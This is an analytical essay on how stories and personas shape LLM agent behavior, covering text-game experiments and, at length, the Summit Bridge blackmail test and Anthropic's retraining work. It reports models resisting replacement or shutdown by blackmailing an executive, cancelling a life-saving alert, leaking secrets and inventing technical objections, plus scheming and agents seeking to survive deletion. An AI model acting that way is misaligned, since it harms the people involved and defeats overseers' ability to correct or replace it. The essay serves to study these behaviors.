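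### The company's own caveats, and a sequel

In their section on limitations, Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal, "rather than as causal claims about the underlying models". Emergence AI repeats the disclaimer at the end of its list of findings. The disclaimer is appropriate because each town was run only once, but some other passages contradict it. According to the paper's definition of its crime indicator, a high count under identical rules shows a propensity of the model rather than the environment, which is a causal claim about the model. The announcement infers a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability from the fact that Gemini's town was both the most inventive and the most violent.

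Outside commentators noted early on that the results depend on the simulation's design. Tyl advises caution because the tools, economy and rules that the developers build in have so much influence. The governance newsletter pointed to the engineered incentives, the small scale and the lack of an independent audit. Tyl still thinks the comparison between models is sound, since only the model changed. That is fair, except that the line naming the model changed too. But the comparison only shows how models differ under this particular script, so it leaves open how much of Gemini's arson would remain if one tool description were rewritten.

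Emergence AI has since run a follow-up. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days, each on a different AI system. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, agents accepted a false report from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed that humans might shut the experiment down, they looked into ways of surviving deletion, the opposite of what Mira did. A shock like this changes both the stakes and the story, because an agent that hears of a coming shutdown has something to lose and also a very well-known role to play.

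## The same task told as three different stories

In the virtual town, the researchers changed the model and kept the script. To measure the effect of a story, the model and its decisions must stay the same while the story changes. Wang, Lester and Srivastava did this in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), using three short text games. The agent is a tenth-grade student investigating a disease outbreak on a tropical research island in the first, a support engineer with an urgent IT ticket in the second, and a detective investigating a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion in the third. Unlike several of the role descriptions in the virtual town, none of these invites the agent to cause trouble.

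### Structural isomorphism

Wang and colleagues call their design structural isomorphism, meaning that the tasks offer the same kinds of decision in the same order under the same limits, and only the story differs. Each of the three games has four stages, six locations and seven scenarios. On every turn, the agent picks from a menu whether to read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source of information only once per stage, and each stage has a turn limit, so it has to choose what to look at.

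The second stage looks like this in the three versions:

| | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Mansion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from stage one | Category of disease | Category of problem | Category of crime |
| Question | Which disease is it? | Which fault is it? | Who is the suspect? |
| Read | Books and posters | Logs and documents | Documents and evidence |
| Talk | People on the island | Users and experts | Witnesses and suspects |
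| Test | Items | Diagnostics | Alibis |

After the agent answers, the program clears the agent's context and passes only the answer to stage three. There the agent looks for the source of transmission, the root cause or the location of the crime, depending on the story. In stage four, it looks for the treatment, the fix or the thief's method.

The three games match closely but not perfectly. The IT game has five characters and the others have seven, while the mansion has 15 documents and the others have 12. Checking an alibi is also rather different from testing an item found on an island, even though both count as tests.

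Ten personas played each game. Each persona described a learning style in about 80 words, such as that of a methodical reader, a sociable learner or someone who prefers hands-on work, and stayed the same in every story. Wang and colleagues avoided direct orders such as "always read before talking", because an agent that obeyed such an order in every story would reveal little about the story's influence. They used three models: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. Every persona played all seven scenarios three times in each story on each model, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

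### How much the story explained

The story changed what the agents did in the same way on all three models. The table shows each action's average share of all actions, as a range from the lowest model's average to the highest. Moves make up the rest.

| Action | Disease outbreak | IT fault | Mansion theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 21–27% | 52–63% | 36–46% |
| Talk | 29–39% | 6–8% | 14–21% |
| Test | 3–6% | 4–7% | 14–19% |

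The IT engineers read logs and hardly spoke to anyone, while the students on the island talked more than they read. Agents ran more tests in the mansion than in the other two stories, but even there they read more than twice as often as they tested.

Wang and colleagues call these habits narrative priors, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way that a task's story sets off, whatever the task's decision structure. They trace the habits to the training text, where medicine is associated with consultation, IT with documentation and crime with forensic work. To test this idea, they built a fourth game about a kitchen inspector. They predicted that agents there would talk more than the average for the first three games, since writing about kitchens is full of people working together. On GPT-4o, talking made up 21.3% of actions in the kitchen game, compared with an average of 17.7% in the other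 three. The prediction was correct, but it was an easy one because the IT game had pulled the average down. The kitchen inspectors talked only slightly more than the detectives, for whom talking made up 18.3% of actions.

To compare the story with the persona, Wang and colleagues used eta-squared (η²), the share of all the variation in a measurement that goes with one factor:

η² = variation between the group averages ÷ total variation

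Variation here means the sum of squared distances from the overall average. Suppose four agents spend these percentages of their actions talking (the numbers are invented):

| | Disease outbreak | IT fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable persona | 32 | 14 |
| Bookish persona | 26 | 8 |

The overall average is 20. The four agents' figures differ from it by 12, 6, 6 and 12 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 360. The story averages are 29 and 11, each 9 points from 20. Replacing every agent's figure with its story's average gives 4 × 81 = 324, so η² for the story is 324 ÷ 360 = 0.9. The persona averages are 23 and 17, each 3 points from 20, so the same calculation gives 4 × 9 = 36 and an η² of 36 ÷ 360 = 0.1. The story therefore explains nine times as much of the variation as the persona.

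In the real data, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Movement on Llama was the one exception among the four actions, with an η² of 0.25 for persona and 0.21 for story. Persona had a statistically significant effect on every action.

The ratio depends on which stories and personas the experimenter picks. If the sociable and bookish agents in the example were a chatterbox and a recluse, 18 points apart instead of 6, both factors would have an η² of 0.5, even though the story's effect would be the same size. Learning styles are mild personas, while a tropical island and an IT help desk are very different settings, so these choices probably raised story's η² relative to persona's. But η² tends to be higher for the factor with more groups, so having ten personas and only three stories should have raised persona's η².

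Similar settings may make less difference. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models the working files of four public services, such as a city's budgeting round and a hospital's ward plan, with loose instructions such as "Do what you want." They sorted the runs by outcome, such as writing nothing, writing filler or writing something that matched the records. Each outcome's share varied by at most 3 percentage points across the four services, while how often a model produced a file or set itself a task ranged from 0% to 90% across the models. The two studies are compatible, since a story can affect how an agent works without affecting what it produces. These outcomes are also much coarser than counts of reading and talking, and the four services were not matched games.

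The agents may instead have been reacting to the verbs on the menu, because "talk" sounds natural in a medical setting. Wang and colleagues replaced the verbs with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA in 21 sessions on GPT-4o. On the island, talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions and reading fell from 29% to 4%. The IT engineers kept reading at about the same rate. The habits therefore don't depend on the verbs, though each game had only seven sessions.

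Explicit orders did not remove the story's influence either. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o agents to devote at least 60% of their actions to reading, talking or testing, the agents did more of what they were told in eight of nine combinations of order and story. The share of those actions still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points. In the mansion, the order to test had no effect. Tests made up only about 19% of GPT-4o's actions there, so it is hard to accept Wang and colleagues' explanation that the detective story had already pushed testing to its limit. A shortage of things to test would explain it better, but that would be a difference in the game's structure rather than its story.

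### Habit or strategy

An agent that wants to fix a computer has a good reason to read the logs if the answer is in them. The reading habit would then be goal-directed, and the story would matter only because it told the agent where to look. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation. If the habits were strategic, they argue, agents that indulged them more should have solved more cases. They tested this by correlating each story's favored action with success, on a scale from −1 to 1:

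| Favored action | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the IT game | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.34 |
| Talking in the disease game | +0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Testing in the mansion | −0.14 | +0.04 | −0.25 |

In the IT game, reading was associated with success and may have contributed to it. In each of the other two stories, the favored action was associated with lower success on two of the three models, although the −0.13 association is too small to rule out chance.

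These figures are decent evidence that the habits were not good strategies, but weaker evidence that they were not strategies at all. Being stuck may cause an agent to keep talking, rather than the other way round. An agent can also pursue a goal with a mistaken idea of how to reach it. Anyone investigating an outbreak would expect the people on the island to know something useful. If they don't, the agent has little chance to find out, because the program clears its context after every stage. Its narrative prior would then be a wrong belief about where the clues are. Telling the agents in advance which sources contain the clues would help settle this. If the students still spent their turns chatting, a mistaken belief could not be the reason.

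Economic games reduce this problem because the prompt states the payoff of each choice. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 versions of each of seven standard games, changing the story but not the payoffs. They used some versions to fit a formula that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs. They then compared this formula, on a new version, with one fitted to that version. Their measure of the gap between the two formulas runs from 0, for no difference, to 1.

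The gap averaged 0.35 across four models, but it was only 0.05 for choices between lotteries and 0.53 for both the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money, and the trust game, in which a player hands over money in the hope of getting some back. The story mattered most when the choice affected another person, as most choices in a simulated town do. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had gaps of 0.05 to 0.13, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on lotteries and two strategic games, not on the dictator or trust games. Asking the other models to reason step by step reduced the gap by 13% on average, but increased it by 21% in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject an unfair split.

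Removing the story doesn't necessarily make models behave better. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presents models with risky situations structured like classic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Adding explicit payoffs to the realistic descriptions moved 14 models an average of 7.7 percentage points toward the self-interested choice. When the prompt contained only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested move in the prisoner's dilemma about 91% of the time. This looks as if the models were pursuing outcomes and the story had restrained them, but a bare payoff table is also a genre cue, because it resembles a game theory textbook exercise in which the correct answer is to defect.

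A more colorful story does not necessarily have a larger effect on a model's decisions, either. *Framing Matters* (2026) compares several ways of rewording a choice on three small open models. Wording that carried a value judgment changed the models' decisions the most, while vivid storytelling had little more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. Changing how dramatic a prompt is may therefore affect decisions less than changing the values it implies, even if both versions are equally dull.

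### Personas that survive a change of story

Within a single story, success rates in the investigation games ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a persona's influence on behavior mostly did not carry over to another story. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the ten personas from behavior in one story and tested it on another, where it was right 10.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on the IT engineers labeled 96.7% of the island sessions as the sociable persona, presumably because nearly everyone on the island talked more than the IT engineers did.

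Wang and colleagues adjusted for these differences between stories to find out which personas did carry over. For each persona, they measured how far its agents departed from the average for their story on 16 features, such as the share of reading or the number of locations visited. They then correlated those departures between each pair of stories and averaged the three correlations. A score of 1 means the persona stands out in the same way in every story, and a score near 0 means little carries over. The sociable persona had the highest average across the models, at 0.44. A persona described as focusing on the big picture scored −0.13.

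Their explanation is that the sociable persona has behavioral anchors. Its description mentions "conversation" and "discussion", which match an available action in every game, whereas no game offers big-picture thinking as an action. An anchor is a feature on which a persona's agents depart from the average by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction, in all three stories. The number of anchors accounts for 65% of the variation in the consistency scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the anchor count and the score both measure how consistently an agent departs from the average on the same 16 features.

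A rewriting experiment on GPT-4o is better evidence. Wang and colleagues kept the sociable persona's attitude but replaced its concrete words with abstract ones, so an agent who "strongly prefers learning through conversation" became one who "values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". The consistency score fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was, because the original score was already low. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the shuffles gave scores above 0.33, so the original score of 0.22 was not clearly better than chance. That score also came almost entirely from the similarity between the IT game and the mansion. The new description is full of jargon as well as abstract, so the model may have had trouble understanding it. A plain but abstract version, such as "values other people's views",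 would have been a fairer comparison.

The experiment had a similar result with a second persona, which likes to examine every source once. Its score fell from 0.86 to 0.37, a drop of 57% from a much higher starting point. But in another table in the paper, this persona scores about zero on GPT-4o. The scores depend on which other personas are in the comparison, which may explain the difference.

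Wang and colleagues advise developers to write "prioritize reading documents" rather than "be thorough". This seems sensible, even if the evidence for anchors is weaker than the headline figure suggests. They also report that the ranking of personas barely changed when they added the kitchen game, but this was likely because three of the four stories used for the new ranking had also been used for the old one.

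### Personas, models and misconduct

None of these games involved wrongdoing. The agent was always trying to solve a problem for other people, and it could not gain anything by lying, stealing or hurting someone. The tasks were short, and by late 2026 all three models were well behind the best available. Wang and colleagues also never changed the payoffs, so the effect of the story can't be compared with the effect of payoffs. Their experiment establishes that a story can change how an agent investigates, but not that it can lead an agent to commit a crime such as arson.

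*AgentMisalignment*, a benchmark that Akshat Naik and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses nine evaluations to measure how often agents, unprompted, pursue goals that conflict with their deployers' intentions. The benchmark varies both the model and the agent's personality. Naik and colleagues report that this kind of misalignment correlates with model size and that giving agents different personalities exposes widespread vulnerabilities.

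Both studies found that a persona can change what an agent does, but they rank different causes. Wang and colleagues compare persona with story, while *AgentMisalignment* compares persona with model. If persona effects depend on the story as much as Wang and colleagues found, a personality that makes an agent misbehave in one evaluation may be harmless in another.

*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in ordinary work scenarios where a risky shortcut was available, such as sending patient records to an outside service to save time. The share of scenarios in which the agent did something risky ranged from 10.7% to 25.6% across 21 models. On one of them, GPT-4.1, the share across eight harmless personas ranged from 17% for a cautious agent to 25.75% for a risk-tolerant one. The rate thus varied by about 15 percentage points across models and about 9 across personas,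 although 21 models are more likely to include extremes than eight personas.

Chen and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 either that its actions had real consequences or that the scenario was fictional. The rate was 21.25% when the scenario was presented as real and 18.75% when it was presented as fictional. This difference amounts to 10 scenarios out of 400 and could easily be chance, though they treat it as a meaningful effect.

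*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) examines groups of agents running on different models, where model also mattered more than persona. The model explained 10% to 32% of the variation in how much the agents commented on posts, depending on how many models were included, while persona explained 6% to 9%.

A single sentence in the prompt can change whether an agent acts safely. In *History Anchors* (2026), agents saw a record of three harmful steps and then chose what to do next. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action. When one added sentence asked them to stay consistent with the earlier behavior, they did so 91% to 98% of the time. That sentence is close to an order, so the result may be mostly instruction-following. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose an unsafe action 76% of the time even with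 the neutral prompt.

Models also differ widely in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of 35 office scenarios in which an agent discovers a threat, such as a plan to replace it, and an opportunity to do something improper about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2% of runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 54.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash also ran the virtual towns with the fewest and the most crimes, respectively, so the difference between them appears in two very different settings. How misconduct relates to model size is less clear, because the smaller models in the GPT-5.4 family misbehaved more often than the largest.

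Zhang and colleagues then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro's misconduct rate fell to about 35% when either was missing. When both were missing, it fell to 0.3%, and no model exceeded 1.3%. The drop resembles a payoff effect, since an agent under no threat has less to gain from misconduct, but removing the threat also changes the story, as removing the shutdown threat from the war game would.

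## Blackmail in a fictional company, and retraining on better stories

The agent also faces replacement in the best-known office test of this kind, which Anthropic published in June 2025 as "agentic misalignment". While reading a company's email, the agent learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Most leading models of the time responded with blackmail. Critics argued that the models had recognized the setup as a story and continued it, and in 2026 a team at Anthropic partly agreed.

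### The test at Summit Bridge

The test is a honeypot scenario, which offers a model an apparent chance to misbehave for gain. Willison describes the setup in *Agentic Misalignment*, a post on a programming blog. The agent oversees email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge. It learns from the messages that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will soon shut it down and install another AI system, and that he is having an affair. Nobody instructs the agent to blackmail Johnson, but it can send email, so it can threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the shutdown.

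Some versions also gave the agent a goal. In one, its primary goal was to serve American interests. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* quotes a prompt to "promote American industrial competitiveness." The new system would have different goals, so the agent could expect the company to abandon the agent's goal after the shutdown.

In a more extreme scenario, Kyle is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert is about to call the emergency services, and the agent has a code that cancels it. Anthropic itself called this setup "extremely contrived" (Fortune, 2025).

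Anthropic tested 16 models. The table shows how often five of them took the harmful action, out of 100 runs each.

| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Canceled the emergency alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

VentureBeat reports that leading models resorted to blackmail 65% to 96% of the time when they faced both a conflicting goal and replacement. Of the five models, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate but canceled the alert most often, so neither rate is a good measure of a model's general willingness to do harm.

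These rates are out of date. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero and that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the whole set of tests. But a perfect score is hard to interpret if the model recognizes the test. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results because the model so often said that it was being tested. Anthropic has largely fixed the original blackmail problem, but it has since found concerning behavior in other simulated workplaces. Not all companies' models have improved as much. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, frequently misbehaved in *AM-Bench*.

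### Shared values, and runs the model took for real

In some runs of an earlier version of the test, which Anthropic described when it released Claude 4, the emails said that the new system shared the current model's values and was more capable. Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84% of those runs, as Willison reports. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values, but by at most 16 percentage points, since it couldn't exceed 100%. A model that only wanted its values to prevail would have had little reason to fight a better successor that shared them. Either Claude was trying to stay in operation for its own sake, or a story about a machine facing shutdown was enough to set off the blackmail. We can't tell which from this comparison, because both versions included the shutdown.

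Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers behind the test, said that either a conflict of goals or a threat to the agent could cause the misbehavior on its own. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes him on this and on a second result in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. When the researchers asked Claude to say whether it thought the situation was real or a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

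This split fits poorly with the simplest version of the story explanation, in which the model knows it is writing fiction and so lets its character do terrible things. Such a model should blackmail more often when it recognizes the fiction. But the split is also weak evidence that belief in the threat caused the blackmail, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs. Claude wrote its own verdict in each run, and the AI in a thriller doesn't normally remark that it is taking a test, so "This is real" could be part of the same story as the threat to Kyle. Researchers could test this better by telling the agent whether the situation is real. Chen and colleagues did so in their work scenarios and found little difference, though the misconduct there was much milder than blackmail.

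### A plot in which every detail matters

Anthropic conceded part of the critics' case in its original report. It warned that placing many important facts side by side in the prompts may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown early in a play has to go off later. By the same rule, an affair mentioned in the prompts would have to come up again.

Lynch's account of how the team wrote the scenario supports this reading. The researchers tried hundreds of prompts before Claude reliably resorted to blackmail. They made the chief executive unreachable, had other employees try and fail to change Kyle's mind, and set an imminent deadline. But these details would also matter to an agent pursuing an outcome, because each closes off another way to avoid the shutdown. Together they make blackmail both the obvious next event in the story and the only action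 likely to prevent the shutdown.

The finished prompts were written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but unchanged they also produced blackmail in other companies' models. According to thezvi, this makes the behavior much less likely to be a weird edge case. That seems right, but it doesn't favor either explanation, since models from different companies probably learned from many of the same stories.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers would not want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the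 blackmail test. Its designers put the agent under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to meet its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived situation.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue that many findings sound alarming only because of the cover story. A model told both to finish a task no matter what and to shut itself down may waver, and researchers then report that it resisted shutdown. They propose giving the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown result comes from the contradictory orders and has nothing to do with survival.

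This would be a good way to measure the effect of a story, and it should work well for conflicting instructions. It is harder to apply to blackmail because a dessert version would have no victim, which would change the payoffs as well as the story.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare the model to an actor, whose real desires we can't infer from a willingness to betray friends on stage. The comparison is fair about desires, but a model playing a role can still do real harm if it has access to a real email account.

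The blogger nostalgebraist called the research "deeply, offensively unserious" and rewrote the scenario. In the new versions, a company planned to switch one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to a model from OpenAI, and the employees behaved more professionally. Claude blackmailed the executive in only 1 of 30 runs, but it resisted the switch in about half of them, including by leaking the affair to colleagues or making up technical reasons to stop the change. It often described the switch as something like its own death. nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original results because the setting was closer to ordinary use.

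Much of this depended on one instruction in the prompt, which told the model to consider its situation and what that meant for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals." nostalgebraist deleted this instruction from the original scenario and one of the rewritten versions.

| | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original plot | Blackmail | Blackmail |
| Rewritten plot | Resistance in about half of 30 runs | Cooperation in all 10 runs |

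The numbers are small, and nostalgebraist described the work as quick and dirty, but the pattern is informative. The dramatic plot led to blackmail even without the instruction, which fits the story explanation. The agent also resisted when it had the instruction but little of the drama. That fits an agent pursuing an outcome, although the instruction comes close to ordering the agent to protect its goals. The misbehavior disappeared when both the drama and the instruction were removed.

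Other writers traced the blackmail to science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. One proposed a test with four conditions. A model would read about an AI that is about to be replaced by a newer one, described in either dramatic or mundane language. It would then either write a science-fiction story about what happens next or give a realistic prediction. If dramatic language produced more misbehavior even in the predictions, that would mean rogue-AI stories influence more than the model's fiction. However, the model would only describe what another AI might do, and a model can expect a character to be treacherous without acting that way itself.

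### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replying to nostalgebraist, agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic and that a large part of the behavior almost certainly came from the model predicting what text would come next, quite possibly in a work of fiction. But Hubinger argued that this doesn't excuse the behavior, because everything a language model does comes from such predictions. Anthropic had trained Claude not to harm people, and Claude should not commit blackmail even in a far-fetched situation. On this view, the test is an existence proof, so one situation in which the training fails is enough. thezvi agrees with Hubinger and adds that misbehavior in an obviously artificial setting is, if anything, worse, since a model that suspects a test has strong reason to behave well.

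Hubinger is right that a model can resort to blackmail without being ordered to, and Summerfield and colleagues are right that the test doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. But showing that blackmail can happen doesn't explain why it does, and the cause matters for predicting whether a model would also misbehave in less dramatic settings.

The test's purpose may help explain its design. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people." A lurid story serves that purpose well, but it also makes the result much harder to interpret, because the features that grip a reader are genre cues for a model.

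### Claude under another name

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, gave the company's fullest account of why the blackmail happened. They considered three possible causes: training meant to make Claude well behaved might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, training meant to make it more capable might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was the main cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training examples were chats in which the model used no tools, so acting as an agent with an email account was new to it. Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of human text. In their view, Claude took the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

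The evidence comes from a related test in which an agent can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. The agent in the original company scenarios also had a different name, Alex.

Changing the agent's name doesn't change what it can gain, so this is one of the cleaner story effects in this area. It also fits the persona selection model, because the safety training seems to have shaped a character called Claude more than the characters Claude plays. Alternatively, a model that sees its own name may be more likely to suspect a test. In another sign of the gap between model and character, Kutasov and colleagues found that their retrained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked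 what "you" think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

The name effect matters for simulated societies, where agents nearly always have invented names. But an invented name evidently doesn't make crime inevitable. In the virtual town, Claude agents called Kade and Lovely broke hardly any laws, though they ran on a newer model and the prompt told them which model it was.

Changing the role can have a larger effect than a random name would suggest. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave models roles such as mother, judge or school principal, with almost no further description. In one comparison on an AI blackmail test, the role alone cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 8%. Zhou and colleagues argue that such a role brings both values and a sense of when they apply. That would make the behavior a matter of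 character rather than plot, since only the role changed. But a school principal is not a machine facing deletion, so the role may instead have worked by making the scenario less like science fiction. Testing a role without strong moral associations, such as plumber, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Retraining on stories about good AI

If Claude had learned from stories how a threatened AI behaves, training on better stories should reduce the misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by generating fiction about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general chat transcripts, and compared it with one trained only on the transcripts. The model trained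 on the stories misbehaved significantly less on the honeypot tests.

A larger experiment combined stories with other documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. Training on a large, well-made collection that emphasized positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another collection, with more than 300 million tokens, reduced it from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have learned from public discussion that it was a test.

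The team also wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows what they call good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many of them described ordinary conversations with users. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good answers.

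These results are impressive because the training documents never mention the test. They show that what a model has read about AI can affect what it does with an email account, even after further training on general chat transcripts. They show less clearly what the stories changed. Each story had an AI as its hero, and the narration often explained why the hero acted well. A model could have learned that stories about AI usually end peacefully, which would change the plot it expected, or it could have learned to play a character with better values, which would change the goals it acted on in that role.

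The comparison model also was not trained on any extra text. Training it on an equal quantity of stories about kind humans, or about nothing in particular, would have shown whether the AI characters mattered. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the retraining stories need to contain.

### Why the cure does not identify the cause

Several treatments without any stories worked as well or better. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining temptations much like those in the tests. They then improved the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons. In another set, a user described a dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule for a good purpose, and the AI gave thoughtful advice but faced no temptation itself. The table shows the average rate of misbehavior, which started at 22%, on three tests: blackmail,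 research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior afterward |
|---|---|---|
| AI declines a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| AI declines and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises a user who has a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data contained no threatened AI and no tools, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. Its quality mattered a great deal. The misbehavior rate was 19% without the final preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely. The model seems to have benefited from learning the reasons for good behavior, which many of the stories also supplied.

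Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. They also made the surrounding prompts more varied. The model then improved faster on the honeypot tests. This supports their idea that the original safety training had a gap, but it doesn't show what filled the gap.

Many different treatments worked, so the success of any one of them can't identify the cause. If the success of training on better stories proved that Claude blackmailed people because of bad stories, the success of training on advice would equally prove that it did so for lack of good advice. The advice results don't refute the story explanation either, because strong enough training could override a tendency wherever it came from. The blackmail rates in the two sets of experiments also can't be compared directly, because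 the experiments started from different models.

Anthropic publicly claimed more than this evidence supports. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributed the blackmail primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." The experiments make it plausible that the behavior came from pretraining, but they don't show that text about AI in particular was responsible. A model could equally have learned blackmail from novels about employees who discover the boss's secret just before being fired.

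Tice and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how writing about AI affects a model's behavior, by controlling the pretraining data. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and for some of them removed almost all discussion of AI from the training text. This improved the models' behavior modestly, but adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI helped far more.

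Removing stories about evil machines from the training data had only a modest effect, which suggests that they are one of several causes of misbehavior. If they were the main cause, removing them should have prevented most of it. The result also shows again that adding good examples can help much more than removing the supposed cause, presumably because good examples teach a model something that removing bad ones can't. However, the evaluation was simple and the models were small, so the relative effects could be different for a large model acting as an agent.

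### Evidence that the agents had goals

Anthropic also ran a version of the server-room scenario that removed any reason to want Kyle dead, a control that critics of the blackmail test often overlook. It reported results only for models that canceled the alert in at most 1% of those runs, including all five models in the first table. DeepSeek-R1, for example, canceled the alert in 94% of runs when Kyle's death would prevent its replacement and in no more than 1% when his death would achieve nothing. The models were therefore not canceling the alert simply because the prompt mentioned a code for doing so.

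The difference of more than 90 percentage points could be an effect of the payoff, but a model completing a thriller would probably spare Kyle too, because a murder without a motive makes a bad story. Removing the threats in *AM-Bench* has the same problem. A more revealing test would keep the motive but make the murder useless, for instance by telling the agent that a colleague will carry out the replacement if Kyle can't. An agent trying to survive would then gain nothing by letting Kyle die, but the story would be just as suspenseful.

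Some of the models' reasoning suggests that they would notice the difference. In one of the rare runs where GPT-4.5 canceled the alert, it first noted that nobody else at the company was willing to carry out the replacement. It was checking whether the death would achieve anything, which goal-directed behavior requires. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, as the war game showed, but here they at least included the fact that determined whether the plan would work.

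Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the models are best understood through the threat of replacement and the incentives it creates, whether or not they have real intentions. It quotes GPT-4.5, which cited an "imminent threat of termination to my existence" in its reasoning. The quote is consistent with that argument, but also with films about rogue computers.

Broader tests also support a goal-directed explanation. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal was the strongest driver of scheming, but it included only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed with such a goal in its prompt.

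Most of these results can be explained by the model playing a character with goals. Changing the AI's name or role changes the character, and misbehavior rises or falls with it. Removing the character's motive nearly eliminates the misbehavior. Pure story completion does not easily explain why models check whether a murder would work, and a single fixed goal of the model's own does not easily explain why a change of name makes sabotage more common. The character explanation is still an inference from separate tests, because no experiment varied both the character and the usefulness of the crime.

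### Real systems taken for simulated ones

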